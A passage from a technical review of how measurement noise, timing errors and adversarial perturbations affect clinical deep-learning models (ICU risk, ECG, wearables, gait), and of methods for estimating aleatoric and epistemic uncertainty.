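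Late entries cause a related problem when a developer sorts the data by time of measurement alone, because the model then gets a more complete record during testing than it will get in use. About 11% of the bedside entries and 10% of the laboratory results dated within the six-hour window reached the database after the window had closed. The researchers excluded these values because a live system would not have had them.

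A 2020 study of networks that predict kidney injury examined such habits more directly. It used the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 recurrent networks, which read a patient's record in time order, using three designs with five random seeds each. All 15 performed about equally well on the ordinary test data.

The researchers then moved each patient's whole record to a different time of day. In a second version, they also removed the blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. Neither change altered the remaining measured values. But staff in these hospitals usually measured creatinine in the morning and also tested patients they were worried about at other times, so the time and choice of tests carried information about how ill a patient seemed.

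Performance fell and varied more between the networks, especially when the researchers made both changes. They looked more closely at two networks that differed only in their random seed and found that one was far more sensitive to the changes than the other. The changes also reversed the two networks' decisions for mostly different patients. Both networks had done equally well on the ordinary test data, so those data could not have revealed this difference.

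A version trained without the time of day predicted equally well on the ordinary test data, so the reliance on time was also unnecessary. Because the changes were much larger than a typical charting delay, we can't estimate from them how often a real timing error would reverse a decision. The experiment does show that test results for one trained network may not apply to another from the same program.

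Timing errors can distort the labels as well. Moving the recorded time of death by 24 hours in eICU altered whether 1,917 of 5,055 deaths counted as deaths within 48 hours, and changed the network's AUROC by 0.05. For death within 30 days, the errors that Ismukhamedova and colleagues tested had almost no effect, because few patients die close to the 30-day cutoff.

### Changes chosen to do the most harm

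The most dramatic result for a deep clinical model comes from an adversarial attack. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours. Their data contained 37,559 intensive care records, and the model's AUROC was 0.91.

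They then searched each record for a small set of changes that would reverse a correct prediction. The search followed the network's gradient and penalised the total size of the changes, so it left most entries unchanged. For more than half of the patients whom the network had correctly classified as survivors, altering 3% of the entries made it predict death. Each record has 912 entries (19 × 48), so 3% is about 27. Correct predictions of death were harder to reverse.

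The changes were below 0.15, and below 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 for a variable's lowest value to 1 for its highest. To compare them with measurement noise, we can convert them to SDs. Sun and colleagues had first removed outliers, keeping only values within 1.5 interquartile ranges of the middle half of the data, so the full scale spans at most four interquartile ranges, or about 5.4 SDs for a Gaussian variable. A change of 0.15 is then about 0.8 SDs, and a change of 0.02 is about 0.1 SDs.

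Suppose the middle half of sodium values lies between 136 and 141 mmol/L. The scale would be at most 20 mmol/L wide, so the largest change would be 3 mmol/L and the average change 0.4 mmol/L. Sodium's normal biological variation has an SD of about 0.7 mmol/L. Many of the changes could therefore be mistaken for this variation, although the largest probably couldn't.

Their combination is much less realistic, because an attacker chooses the direction of every change. If 27 entries were equally influential, changing them all to push the logit the same way would move it about five times the standard deviation produced by independent random errors of the same size (√27 ≈ 5.2). Real errors would also affect the other 885 entries, so this comparison doesn't show how often ordinary noise would flip a prediction.

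The pattern of the altered entries is artificial too. Sun and colleagues filled missing values with the average of the patient's other values for the same variable. If a laboratory measured creatinine only twice in 48 hours, an error in one result would also shift every filled-in value, whereas the attack can change the value for a single hour.

The decision boundary also made some predictions easier to reverse than the labels "alive" and "dead" suggest. Only 11% of the patients died, but the researchers trained the network on a sample in which half did. If the network is otherwise well calibrated, its prediction of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 11%. A prediction could therefore change from "alive" to "dead" even when the patient was still likely to survive. Only 41% of the patients predicted to die did so.

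Sun and colleagues intended the attack mainly to find the entries that staff should check. The network was most vulnerable to changes to measurements from recent hours. Sodium, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate were the most vulnerable measurements when the attack changed the prediction from "alive" to "dead", and creatinine, sodium and lactate were the most vulnerable in the other direction. Temperature was among the least vulnerable in both directions.

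This ranking is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't show which measurement errors are most harmful, because it leaves out how noisy each measurement is. Sodium is near the top of both lists, but the body keeps it very steady, so ordinary sodium errors may matter less than errors in a noisier variable with a lower score.

For two example patients, raising the sodium value about eight hours before the prediction lowered the predicted risk of death, while raising it in the last hour increased that risk. The network seems to have responded to the change in sodium over time, so a constant error would probably distort the predicted risk less than a varying one.

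### Why some effects are large and others negligible

The smallest and largest effects both come from deep networks, so the type of model can't explain the disagreement. The two tests differ in almost every other way. Ismukhamedova and colleagues added random noise to inputs that had little effect on their network's output, whereas Sun and colleagues searched for the few entries that most affected theirs.

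The effect of an input error depends on both its size and how much the model relies on that input. By the first-order rule, a network with a slope of 0.01 logits per standard unit would change its output very little even under ten times the noise that Ismukhamedova and colleagues used. With a slope of 3, noise of 0.1 standard units would give the logit an SD of 0.3. Reporting that a model is "robust to 10% noise" is therefore of little use without naming the inputs and measuring how much the model relies on them.

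A mismatch between training data and the data a model later receives can make predictions worse even when the altered values look harmless. The intensive care network, trained with zeros in place of missing values, gave misleading predictions when gaps were filled with averages, although an average is a sensible substitute. A similar mismatch may explain why the COVID-19 models performed poorly on data with extra noise unless their training data also contained it. Khademi and colleagues, by contrast, used noisy data in training as well, and their models relied less on the codes as a result.

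The studies also disagree partly because they used different outcome measures. Sun and colleagues counted reversed predictions, while Yesil and colleagues and Ismukhamedova and colleagues mainly compared AUROCs, which can barely change even when individual recommendations do. Under the same assumptions as in the first table, noise that lowers an AUROC of 0.897 by 0.0005 would move about 1.4% of patients across the threshold, or about 140 of the 9,806 test patients in the intensive care study. The true number was probably smaller, since most of those patients had no ECG for the noise to alter, but the AUROC alone can't rule out a change of that size.

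## What tests on ECG and other sensor signals have found

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. Computers interpreted ECGs long before deep learning, and their readings could be unstable. In *Computer treason*, Spodick and Bishop (1997) compared the computer's readings of 92 pairs of ECGs recorded one minute apart. The two readings differed grossly in 36 pairs (39%).

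Hearts rarely change that much in a minute. In *Clinical added value of triplicate electrocardiograms*, clinicians noticed a change in only four (0.8%) of 505 sets of three ECGs recorded within ten minutes. The patients and the definition of a change were different, but this suggests that most of the 39% came from the program. Schijvenaars writes in a thesis on such programs that differences that don't matter for diagnosis could lead to an entirely different reading. Moving the electrodes had a smaller effect in a simulation with 746 people. According to *Effect of electrode positioning on ECG interpretation by computer*, at most 6% of the computer's classifications changed in an important way.

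These programs were not deep networks, so the 39% can't tell us how a current network would behave.

### Noise in a signal

An error in a creatinine result affects one number. A ten-second ECG sampled 125 times per second has 1,250 numbers per lead (a lead is one view of the heart's voltage), and the errors in neighbouring samples are usually related. A network can average out independent errors. Averaging 25 neighbouring samples, which cover a fifth of a second, reduces independent noise to a fifth of its size, but leaves a slow drift almost intact because the drift hardly changes in that time.

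Whether a filter can remove noise depends on the noise's frequencies. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* gives the usual frequency range of the ECG in clinical monitoring as 0.05 to 45 Hz (cycles per second).

Baseline wander is a slow drift of the whole trace, caused by breathing and body movement. It lies between 0.05 and 1 Hz, so a filter can remove most of it. Interference from mains electricity, at 50 or 60 Hz, is also easy to filter out. Muscle noise comes from the electrical activity of muscles other than the heart. *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network* simulates it at 20 to 100 Hz. This range overlaps with that of the ECG, so a filter that removes all the noise also removes part of the heartbeat signal.

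Electrode movement is harder to deal with. *ARTA* (2026) explains that it can produce shapes like the QRS complex, the tall spike of each heartbeat, so a program may count beats that never happened or miss real ones. If an electrode loses contact, its signal may go flat or contain only noise.

These problems often come in episodes, for example when a patient turns over in bed, and even a short episode can ruin a measurement. If a heart beats exactly once a second for a minute and the program misses one beat, one interval appears to last two seconds, and the standard deviation of the intervals rises from zero to about 130 milliseconds. A model that uses irregular intervals as a sign of atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, could then wrongly detect it.

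The network in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) judges whether a recording is clean enough to use, but it tends to fail on abnormally shaped beats. A hospital that used such a network to discard noisy recordings might also lose data from some of its sickest patients.

Many watches use an optical sensor instead of electrodes. Like a pulse oximeter, it tracks each pulse of blood with light. Hand or forearm movement and loose straps disturb this signal.

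### Measuring the noise

Tests describe the strength of the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

Power is the average of the squared signal. If the noise has 0.32 times the amplitude of the ECG, it has 0.32² ≈ 0.10 times the power, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is about 10 dB. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) uses this level as its clinical reference because earlier work had found it to be the average for muscle noise. The noise has half the amplitude of the ECG at 6 dB, the same amplitude at 0 dB, and twice the amplitude at −6 dB.

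At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, noise can still be large relative to the small parts of an ECG, because the tall QRS complex contributes most of the signal's power. If the ECG has a root-mean-square voltage of 0.25 mV, the noise has one of about 0.08 mV. The P wave, whose absence helps doctors recognise atrial fibrillation, is often only about 0.1 mV high.

The SNR of a whole recording also hides short episodes of noise. If noise is as strong as the ECG for one second out of ten and absent the rest of the time, the SNR is 0 dB during that second but 10 dB overall.

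Researchers usually add noise to clean recordings, because they need to know what the signal would have been without it. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026) notes that such a clean reference is usually unavailable for recordings that were noisy from the start. Much of the added noise comes from the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database, which has one half-hour recording each of real baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode movement. The database also includes ECGs with noise added in alternating two-minute segments, which imitates noise that comes and goes (*Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources*, 2025). But half an hour of electrode movement can't represent every patient and device, and a network trained and tested on the same half-hour may learn to ignore only that particular noise.

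### Small changes that misled a network

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020), Han, Hu and colleagues tested a 13-layer network that had won a public competition. The network sorts single-lead ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise, with 88% accuracy. They searched for small changes to the ECGs that would alter the network's classification, and found them for 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. In one example, the network classified the original ECG as normal with 99% confidence and the altered one as atrial fibrillation with 100% confidence.

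The usual attack moves every sample up or down separately. This leaves small square steps in the trace, which a heart doesn't produce. When two specialists saw pairs of original and altered ECGs, they picked out the altered one 95% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore built smoothing into the attack, making each change a weighted average over neighbouring samples. The specialists then picked out the altered ECG only 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also judged that almost all altered ECGs still showed the same rhythm as the originals.

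A smooth change to the signal looks plausible but may still be unlikely, because ordinary noise does not follow the network's gradient as the search did. In a linear model with 1,250 independent and equally noisy inputs, the worst error would change the output about 35 times (√1,250) as much as a typical random error of the same overall size. Smoothing narrows this gap because neighbouring samples can no longer vary independently.

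Han and colleagues also showed that the misleading ECGs were not isolated cases. They added random noise to the changes they had found and smoothed them again, and for 87.6% of the altered recordings the resulting ECGs still misled the network. Because they started from a successful attack each time, this figure does not estimate how often the network fails naturally. Estimating that would require adding ordinary noise to ordinary recordings.

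### ECG networks under ordinary noise

Tests of this kind have found much smaller effects. The table shows results from three studies published in 2026.

| Test and measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), F1 over all beats | 0.848 | 0.846 at 24 dB, 0.849 at 18 dB, 0.841 at 12 dB, 0.820 at 6 dB |
| *DeepArrhythmia*, average F1 of the beat types | 0.561 | 0.487 at 6 dB |
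| *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, F1 for atrial fibrillation | 0.857 | 0.795 at 0 dB |
| *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, F1 for other abnormal rhythms | 0.851 | 0.780 at 0 dB |
| *From one to twelve*, correlation with the true leads | 0.673 | 0.686 at 10 dB, 0.674 at 5 dB, 0.611 at 0 dB |

The overall F1 of *DeepArrhythmia* fell by 0.028 at 6 dB, but its average F1 across beat types fell by 0.074. Most beats in the test are normal, so they dominate the overall score, while the average gives each beat type equal weight. Noise did more harm to the rare types and to beats that the model recognises by their shape. The single-lead study also found larger losses for rhythms with few training examples. An overall score can therefore change little while the model becomes noticeably worse at finding the patients who need attention.

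The network in *From one to twelve*, which reconstructs a standard 12-lead ECG from one lead, did slightly better with moderate noise than with none. Random noise adds no information about the heart, so the network was probably not well fitted to clean signals. According to the study, simulated noise is no substitute for real wearable recordings.

All the noise in the table is artificial and most of it is Gaussian, which probably makes the networks look more robust than they are. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* (2021), networks trained on clean ECGs lost less than 0.04 in F1 under baseline wander. Under motion or electrode movement, they lost about 0.1 when the input was an image of the signal's frequencies over time, and about 0.2 with another kind of image. The loss depended on both the type of noise and the input format, neither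 of which the SNR measures.

More recent tests with recorded noise look encouraging but are hard to generalise from. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) added random excerpts from the noise database at 15 to 0 dB, and its network outperformed the alternatives under all three types of noise. This ranks the networks but doesn't show how many patients' results changed, which a hospital would also need to know. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* reports an accuracy above 99% at both 18 and 12 dB. However, the researchers had trained that network on noisy beats made by the same procedure, and the 1,000 test beats at each level came from only ten recordings. Beats from one recording tend to look alike, so these provide much less evidence than beats from 1,000 patients would.

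Most of these networks identify rhythms or beats, which the tall QRS complex makes much easier. Noise might affect predictions based on fainter features more. *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices for scalable cardiovascular screening* reports an encouraging result for left ventricular systolic dysfunction, a weak pumping action that doctors usually diagnose by ultrasound. A network adapted to noise detected it in noisy single-lead ECGs with an AUROC of 0.87.

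### Foundation models and missing leads

*TRACE* (2026) compares ECGFounder, a foundation model pretrained on a large collection of ECGs, with smaller networks under Gaussian noise at about 14 dB, slow drift and missing leads. The researchers fixed the decision thresholds on clean data, as a hospital would have to. On two of the datasets, ECGFounder's pretraining gave it an advantage under drift, but on clean ECGs, with Gaussian noise and with missing leads, the study's own small network beat every other network trained by the same recipe.

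The drift had an SNR of only 3 dB, but its frequency was 0.2 Hz, and the usual filter removes everything below 0.5 Hz. The researchers deliberately added the drift after the filter to test how the networks would perform if it wasn't removed, so ECGFounder's advantage may disappear in a system whose filter works.

Missing leads can matter more than noise. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) tested eight foundation models with only lead I, the lead that a smartwatch typically records. The models' average AUROC over 24 tasks ranged from 0.527, which is close to guessing, to 0.759. Results also varied by task, with ECGFounder reaching 0.952 on one set of diagnoses and 0.661 on another. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model specifically to handle noise and missing leads. It ranked first or second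 across the conditions they tested on one large dataset.

### Wearable optical sensors and seizure detection

The choice of network made a large difference in a test of optical sensors. *A multitask Transformer-VAE framework for robust PPG denoising and atrial fibrillation screening* simulated five disturbances, including hand motion and poor contact, at 10 to 2 dB. With poor contact at 2 dB, the study's own network detected atrial fibrillation with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.781 and 0.732 for two other networks. Its AUROC was also the most stable, falling by at most 0.033 under any disturbance.

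A network can be stable and still perform poorly. In *CMEpiNet*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a network that detects epileptic seizures from wearable recordings of the brain, heart and muscles. They divided the signals into two-second windows and replaced 20% or 30% of the windows with Gaussian noise.

| AUROC | No windows replaced | 20% replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMEpiNet | 0.663 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
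| Simpler network | 0.696 | 0.689 | 0.687 |

CMEpiNet's AUROC fell less, but the simpler network had a higher AUROC even with 30% of its windows replaced. Su and colleagues put more weight on how many whole seizures a network finds at a given rate of false alarms. Their summary score for this stayed at 0.761 for CMEpiNet and fell from 0.760 to 0.728 for the simpler network.

CMEpiNet's stability is hard to explain. If 30% of the windows contained no information and the network judged each window separately, its AUROC should have fallen to about 0.63 or lower, assuming roughly Gaussian scores. It may have used information from neighbouring windows. The noise also had the same power as the signal it replaced, so it would have had little effect on a network that relies on signal strength. But the summary score stayed the same to four decimal places under both noise levels, and when the researchers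 shifted the heart and muscle signals by up to two seconds, so it is worth checking that the altered data reached that part of the evaluation.

### Gait studies and the role of depth

A study of how people walk is evidence against the idea that depth makes a network's predictions unstable, although deep networks can amplify errors from layer to layer. Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, trained several models to identify 57 healthy people from the forces their feet exerted on the ground. They then added Gaussian noise to more and more of the input values, in random order. In the table, a higher loss score means that accuracy fell more as the noise spread.

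| Model | Accuracy without noise | Loss score, noise SD 0.5 | Loss score, noise SD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | 95.4% | 40.5 | 45.6 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 4.0 | 18.6 |
| Three layers, 64 units each | 88.3% | 16.2 | 27.6 |
| Three layers, 256 units each | 96.6% | 8.9 | 20.8 |
| Three layers, 1,024 units each | 98.8% | 5.4 | 16.7 |
| Convolutional network A | 99.1% | 6.1 | 18.2 |
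| Convolutional network C3 | 99.2% | 12.2 | 27.5 |

The linear network was by far the most fragile, and the wider three-layer networks were more stable than the narrow one. Horst and colleagues credit depth with making predictions more robust. But the linear support vector machine did about as well as the best networks, so a model can be stable without depth. The two linear models differ mainly in how they are trained. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, which leaves room for errors in the input. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that linear models can also be vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

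Identifying healthy people is a different task from predicting risk. The noise was also independent from one value to the next, so a wide network may average it out well but still fail if a force plate drifts.

In *Computer vision-derived gait-state tracking of acute treatment response in Parkinson's disease*, Lange, Adaçay and colleagues (2026) used deep networks to reconstruct patients' movements from ordinary video, and a linear model to turn 23 movement features into a score of how well treatment was working. They then added independent noise to the features, with an SD of 5% to 50% of each feature's own SD. The noisy scores still ranked the walks much as before, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But they warn that real errors in reconstructing movement from video depend on the patient's pose and affect features together. They also added the noise after the deep networks had run, so the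 test covers only the linear model.

How much measurement errors change the model's output depends on whether the errors in its two most heavily weighted features are related. The logit rises by 2.09 per SD of upper-spine speed and falls by 1.83 per SD of lower-spine speed. Independent errors of 0.5 SD in both features would give the logit an error with an SD of about 1.4. A camera error that raised both features by 0.5 SD would raise the logit by only 0.13, because the two effects nearly cancel, while one that raised one feature and lowered the other by the same amount would move it by almost 2.

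Repeated recordings avoid the need to guess how errors are related. When patients in Lange and colleagues' external datasets walked again in the same state, the scores of single walks had an SD of 0.63 to 1.29 units. In a separate group of patients, medication raised the score by 0.97 units on average. The variation between walks is large enough to hide the effect of treatment in a single walk, though some of it is real, because nobody walks exactly the same way twice. Each of the researchers' own recordings combines about five passes, which they estimate reduces the SD by a factor of √5, to 0.28–0.58 units.

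## Separating noise in the data from ignorance in the model

A patient's predicted risk can change when someone measures the inputs again or when the developer retrains the network. Better measurements would reduce the first kind of change, and more training data would reduce the second, so it helps to know how large each is for a given patient.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, 2020) defines both kinds of uncertainty for a network that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The network has weights w and turns a patient's inputs x into a risk f(x, w), the probability that the outcome occurs.

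Aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty, is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even if we know the correct risk for a patient with inputs x. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, is uncertainty about that risk. It arises because many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well but give this patient different risks.

In both definitions, x is what the hospital recorded, so input noise counts as aleatoric uncertainty, along with everything else that makes patients with identical records have different outcomes.

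For classifiers, developers usually measure the two parts with entropy. The entropy of a risk p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at a risk of 50%. Suppose several equally plausible networks give a patient different risks, with an average of p̄. Then

H(p̄) = average of the networks' entropies + mutual information

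The left side is the total uncertainty. The average, also called the expected entropy, is the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part. It measures how much we would learn about which network is right by observing the patient's outcome, and it is zero if all the networks agree. The table shows two patients, each with predictions from two networks.

| Risks from the two networks | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
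|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2% and 38% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Both patients have an average risk of 20%, so a doctor who sees only the average can't tell them apart.

This split does not isolate input noise, because a risk of 20% expresses uncertainty about the outcome even when the inputs are exact. Suppose all networks agree on 20% for two further patients. The first patient's inputs are exact. The second has a noisy reading whose true value is equally likely to give a risk of 5% or 35%. The expected entropy is 0.72 bits for both, so the split does not distinguish them. For the second patient, a perfect measurement would lower the expected entropy to 0.61 bits on average, so the noise accounts for only 0.11 of the 0.72 bits.

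The expected entropy for one patient can fall when an input gets noisier. If a patient's predicted risk is 50% with an exact reading, a model trained on noisy readings might predict 30%, because regression dilution pulls predictions towards the average. The entropy then drops from 1 bit to 0.88. If the predictions are calibrated, noise can't lower the average entropy over all patients, but a doctor is usually concerned with one patient.

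### A network that allows for input noise

Martin and Elster give input noise its own term. Their errors-in-variables network assumes that

recorded value = true value + input noise

outcome = f(true value) + outcome noise

Here f is the network, the outcome is a continuous quantity and both kinds of noise are Gaussian. Nobody observes the true values, so training has to consider several possibilities for each case:

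1. Draw five possible true values around the recorded value.
2. Draw a version of the network by switching off random units.
3. Calculate how probable the actual outcome is for each possible true value.
4. Average these five probabilities and take the logarithm.
5. Adjust the weights to raise this logarithm, with a penalty for large weights.

For M cases and L draws per case, the loss that training minimises is

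loss = −(1/M) Σₘ log[(1/L) Σₗ p(outcome m | true value l)] + penalty

Training takes the logarithm of the average probability, so the outcome has to be probable for only some of the possible true values. If training averaged the logarithms instead, the outcome would have to be probable for every value drawn, which would favour a flatter curve.

Martin and Elster first tried to learn the size of both the input noise and the outcome noise, but the estimated input noise often shrank to zero. They therefore fix δ, the ratio of the input noise SD to the outcome noise SD, and learn only the outcome noise SD. With δ = 0, the method becomes an ordinary network. As δ rises, the estimated outcome noise falls, because the input noise accounts for more of the scatter. A hospital with replicate measurements could set the input noise directly, but it would need a different value for each input, and the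 published method uses one value for all of them.

A second simplification matters more for clinical data. In their experiments, Martin and Elster treat all true values as equally likely before measurement, so the draws centre on the recorded value. For a straight line, this removes the correction for regression dilution. They also describe a version with a Gaussian distribution of true values, whose draws centre on a value closer to the average, as in the re-measurement draw. This version is the better choice for most laboratory values.

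After training, they draw several possible true values and several versions of the network, and calculate the prediction for every combination. The variance of these predictions has two parts:

- **Epistemic:** the variance between networks for each possible true value, averaged over the true values.
- **Aleatoric:** the variance between possible true values, after averaging the networks' predictions for each one.

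Outcome noise is a third part of the uncertainty. Martin and Elster add it only when the aim is to predict an individual noisy outcome, and they consider it wrong to include it when the aim is to estimate f.

They tested the method on two invented problems with known true curves. One had a single input and 300 training cases, and the other had five inputs and 100,000 cases. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true curve, averaged over 20 training runs.

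| Problem | SD of the input noise | Errors-in-variables network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 0.05 | 97% | 90% |
| One input | 0.10 | 91% | 72% |
| Five inputs | 0.05 | 96% | 80% |
| Five inputs | 0.10 | 79% | 42% |

The predictions themselves did not improve, with the same typical error on the first problem and a slightly larger one on the second (0.85 compared with 0.80 at the higher noise level). The ordinary network's intervals covered only epistemic uncertainty, so they were bound to be too narrow with noisy inputs. Martin and Elster also set δ close to the true ratio, which they knew because they had added the noise themselves. They couldn't check the intervals on two real datasets, of wine quality and house prices, because the true curve is unknown. They did not test clinical data or yes-or-no outcomes.

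### A worked example

The same variance split applies to a predicted risk. In this example, two networks each predict a patient's risk for two draws of the noisy inputs.

| | First draw | Second draw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Network B | 14% | 26% | 20% |
| Average | 12% | 28% | 20% |

The average risks for the two draws are 12% and 28%, each 8 percentage points from the overall mean of 20%, so input noise contributes a variance of 0.08² = 0.0064. Within each draw, the networks' predictions are each 2 points from their average, so the choice of network contributes 0.02² = 0.0004. These add up to 0.0068, the variance of the four risks.

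The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a risk of 20% is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The remaining 0.1532 comes from chance, which neither a better measurement nor a better choice between these networks would remove. Because this part is by far the largest, we can learn little about input noise from a measure that combines the two.

Even so, the recommendation for this patient depends on the noise. If the decision threshold is 20%, both networks recommend no action on the first draw and an alert on the second, so a new measurement could change the recommendation, while switching networks would not. A developer who ran both networks only on the recorded values might get 20% from each and notice neither problem.

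A real test needs more networks and more draws, for instance ten networks and 100 draws, with the same draws for every network. An ordinary network should receive simulated re-measurements, because it was trained on noisy readings, and an errors-in-variables network should receive possible true values.

### How the estimators work

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually with different random seeds. The variation between their predictions for one patient is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

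A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight, typically a Gaussian. Training adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each distribution. To make a prediction, the program draws a set of weights, runs the network and repeats this many times. This takes fewer parameters than an ensemble. Dusenberry and colleagues' best Bayesian neural network for predicting deaths in one hospital's intensive care units had 7.2 million parameters, while their ensemble had 200 networks with 6.2 million each. The AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.861 for the Bayesian network and 0.864 for the ensemble.

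Dropout sampling takes even less computation. Developers often switch off random units in a network during training to prevent overfitting. If they leave this switching on afterwards, each run on the same input gives a slightly different prediction. How much the predictions vary depends on how many units are switched off, and where. *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) cites evidence that dropout uncertainty tends to be uniform across inputs, so it may not rise for patients unlike those in the training data.

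Evidential learning needs only one run of one network. For a continuous outcome, the network outputs four numbers: the prediction itself and three others, ν, α and β. These define a distribution over the possible means and variances of the outcome. The two parts are

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is therefore the aleatoric variance divided by ν, which acts like a number of supporting observations.

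### Do the estimates respond to the right thing?

If these methods separate the two parts, adding noise to the inputs should mainly raise the aleatoric estimate. *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (Tan, Wang and McBeth, 2024) tested this on scans of patients with head and neck cancer, using networks that predict the radiation dose at each point of the body, not a risk. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the scans and measured how far the distribution of each uncertainty estimate shifted. The shift was about ten times as large for the evidential network's aleatoric estimate and the ensemble's estimate as for the evidential network's epistemic estimate and the dropout estimate.

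Tan and colleagues consider this compatible with the usual meaning of the two terms. But noise with an SD of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes a scan unlike anything in the training data, so epistemic uncertainty should have risen as well, and its small response may be a weakness. Tan and colleagues also divided each estimate by its largest value before comparing the distributions, so the result describes a change in their shape and doesn't show how much the uncertainty grew. The ensemble's strong response is also hard to reconcile with their interpretation, because developers commonly use variation between networks to measure epistemic uncertainty.

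*Quantifying the impact of Gaussian noise on aleatoric uncertainty in healthcare data* uses data closer to the usual inputs of a risk model. It compares Bayesian networks, dropout sampling, ensembles and evidential learning on tables of heart disease and diabetes data. As noise increased, aleatoric uncertainty rose consistently, while accuracy and calibration got worse. Ensembles were the most robust to the noise, and uncertainty changed most sharply with evidential learning.

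In *Modeling the Uncertainty in Electronic Health Records*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data and to estimate its own noise level for each patient. A second output gives this noise level as the standard deviation of the noise added to the final scores during training. As the researchers deleted more of the test patients' measurements and filled the gaps, the median uncertainty rose and the AUROC fell.

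Such a network can learn that a patient with many gaps is hard to predict, because the gaps are part of its input. Ordinary measurement error is not visible in the input. A recorded creatinine of 1.18 mg/dL looks the same whether the true value is 1.18 or 1.10, so the developer still has to get the size of this noise from replicate measurements or from the laboratory.

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty have been unreliable in intensive care. The transformers in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.868 and good calibration. But both Bayesian layers and ensembles critically underestimated epistemic uncertainty, and neither reliably recognised patients unlike those in the training data.

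*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025) compares an ensemble of eight transformers with a "distance-aware" method. This method constrains the network's layers so that patients with different inputs keep distinct internal representations, and its uncertainty grows with a patient's distance from the training cases. The researchers altered patients' records in two ways and counted how many altered records fell below the uncertainty cutoff that flagged the most uncertain 30% of unaltered patients.

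| Alteration | Missed by the ensemble | Missed by the distance-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in place of entries | 1.6% | under 0.7% |
| Entries swapped with those of other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

Flagging 30% of records at random would miss 70%, so both methods do better than chance. But even the better method missed more than a fifth of the records with swapped entries, which resemble results filed under the wrong patient. The ensemble also failed to flag some records in which at least half the entries were random numbers. The remaining misses may occur partly because a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different entries, do not preserve distances.

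The test also shows that an input error can raise epistemic uncertainty. A small error leaves a record that still looks like an ordinary patient's, but a large one may produce a combination of values that was absent from the training data.

### Retraining as a partial view of epistemic uncertainty

Retraining a network and comparing the predictions is the most direct way to observe epistemic uncertainty. Dusenberry and colleagues trained 200 recurrent networks that differed only in their random seed. Their AUROC hardly varied (mean 0.862, SD 0.003), and they were well calibrated overall. But the highest and lowest risks predicted for the same patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. This is the gap between the two most extreme of 200 predictions, so two randomly chosen networks would usually differ by much less.

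In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict emergency admissions within 30 days, either for any cause or for one of three diseases. They trained each model ten times on records from Stanford's hospitals. To compare how two runs ranked the patients, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of patients that both runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

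For diabetes, τ was 0.59 for the neural network and 0.91 for logistic regression. Two runs of the network therefore ordered roughly one pair in five differently, compared with one in 20 for logistic regression. Scarce outcomes can't fully explain the network's lower τ. The training data contained only 701 diabetes admissions among five million predictions, but the network for chronic lung disease had 1,228 admissions and reached a τ of 0.95, slightly higher than logistic regression's.

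*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) proposes two measures for individual patients. The interval width is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks across repeated training. The decision flip rate is the share of pairs of retrained models that give the patient different recommendations, which is one way to calculate the retraining flip rate. If a share q of the models recommends action, this rate is about 2q(1 − q), so it can't go much above 50%.

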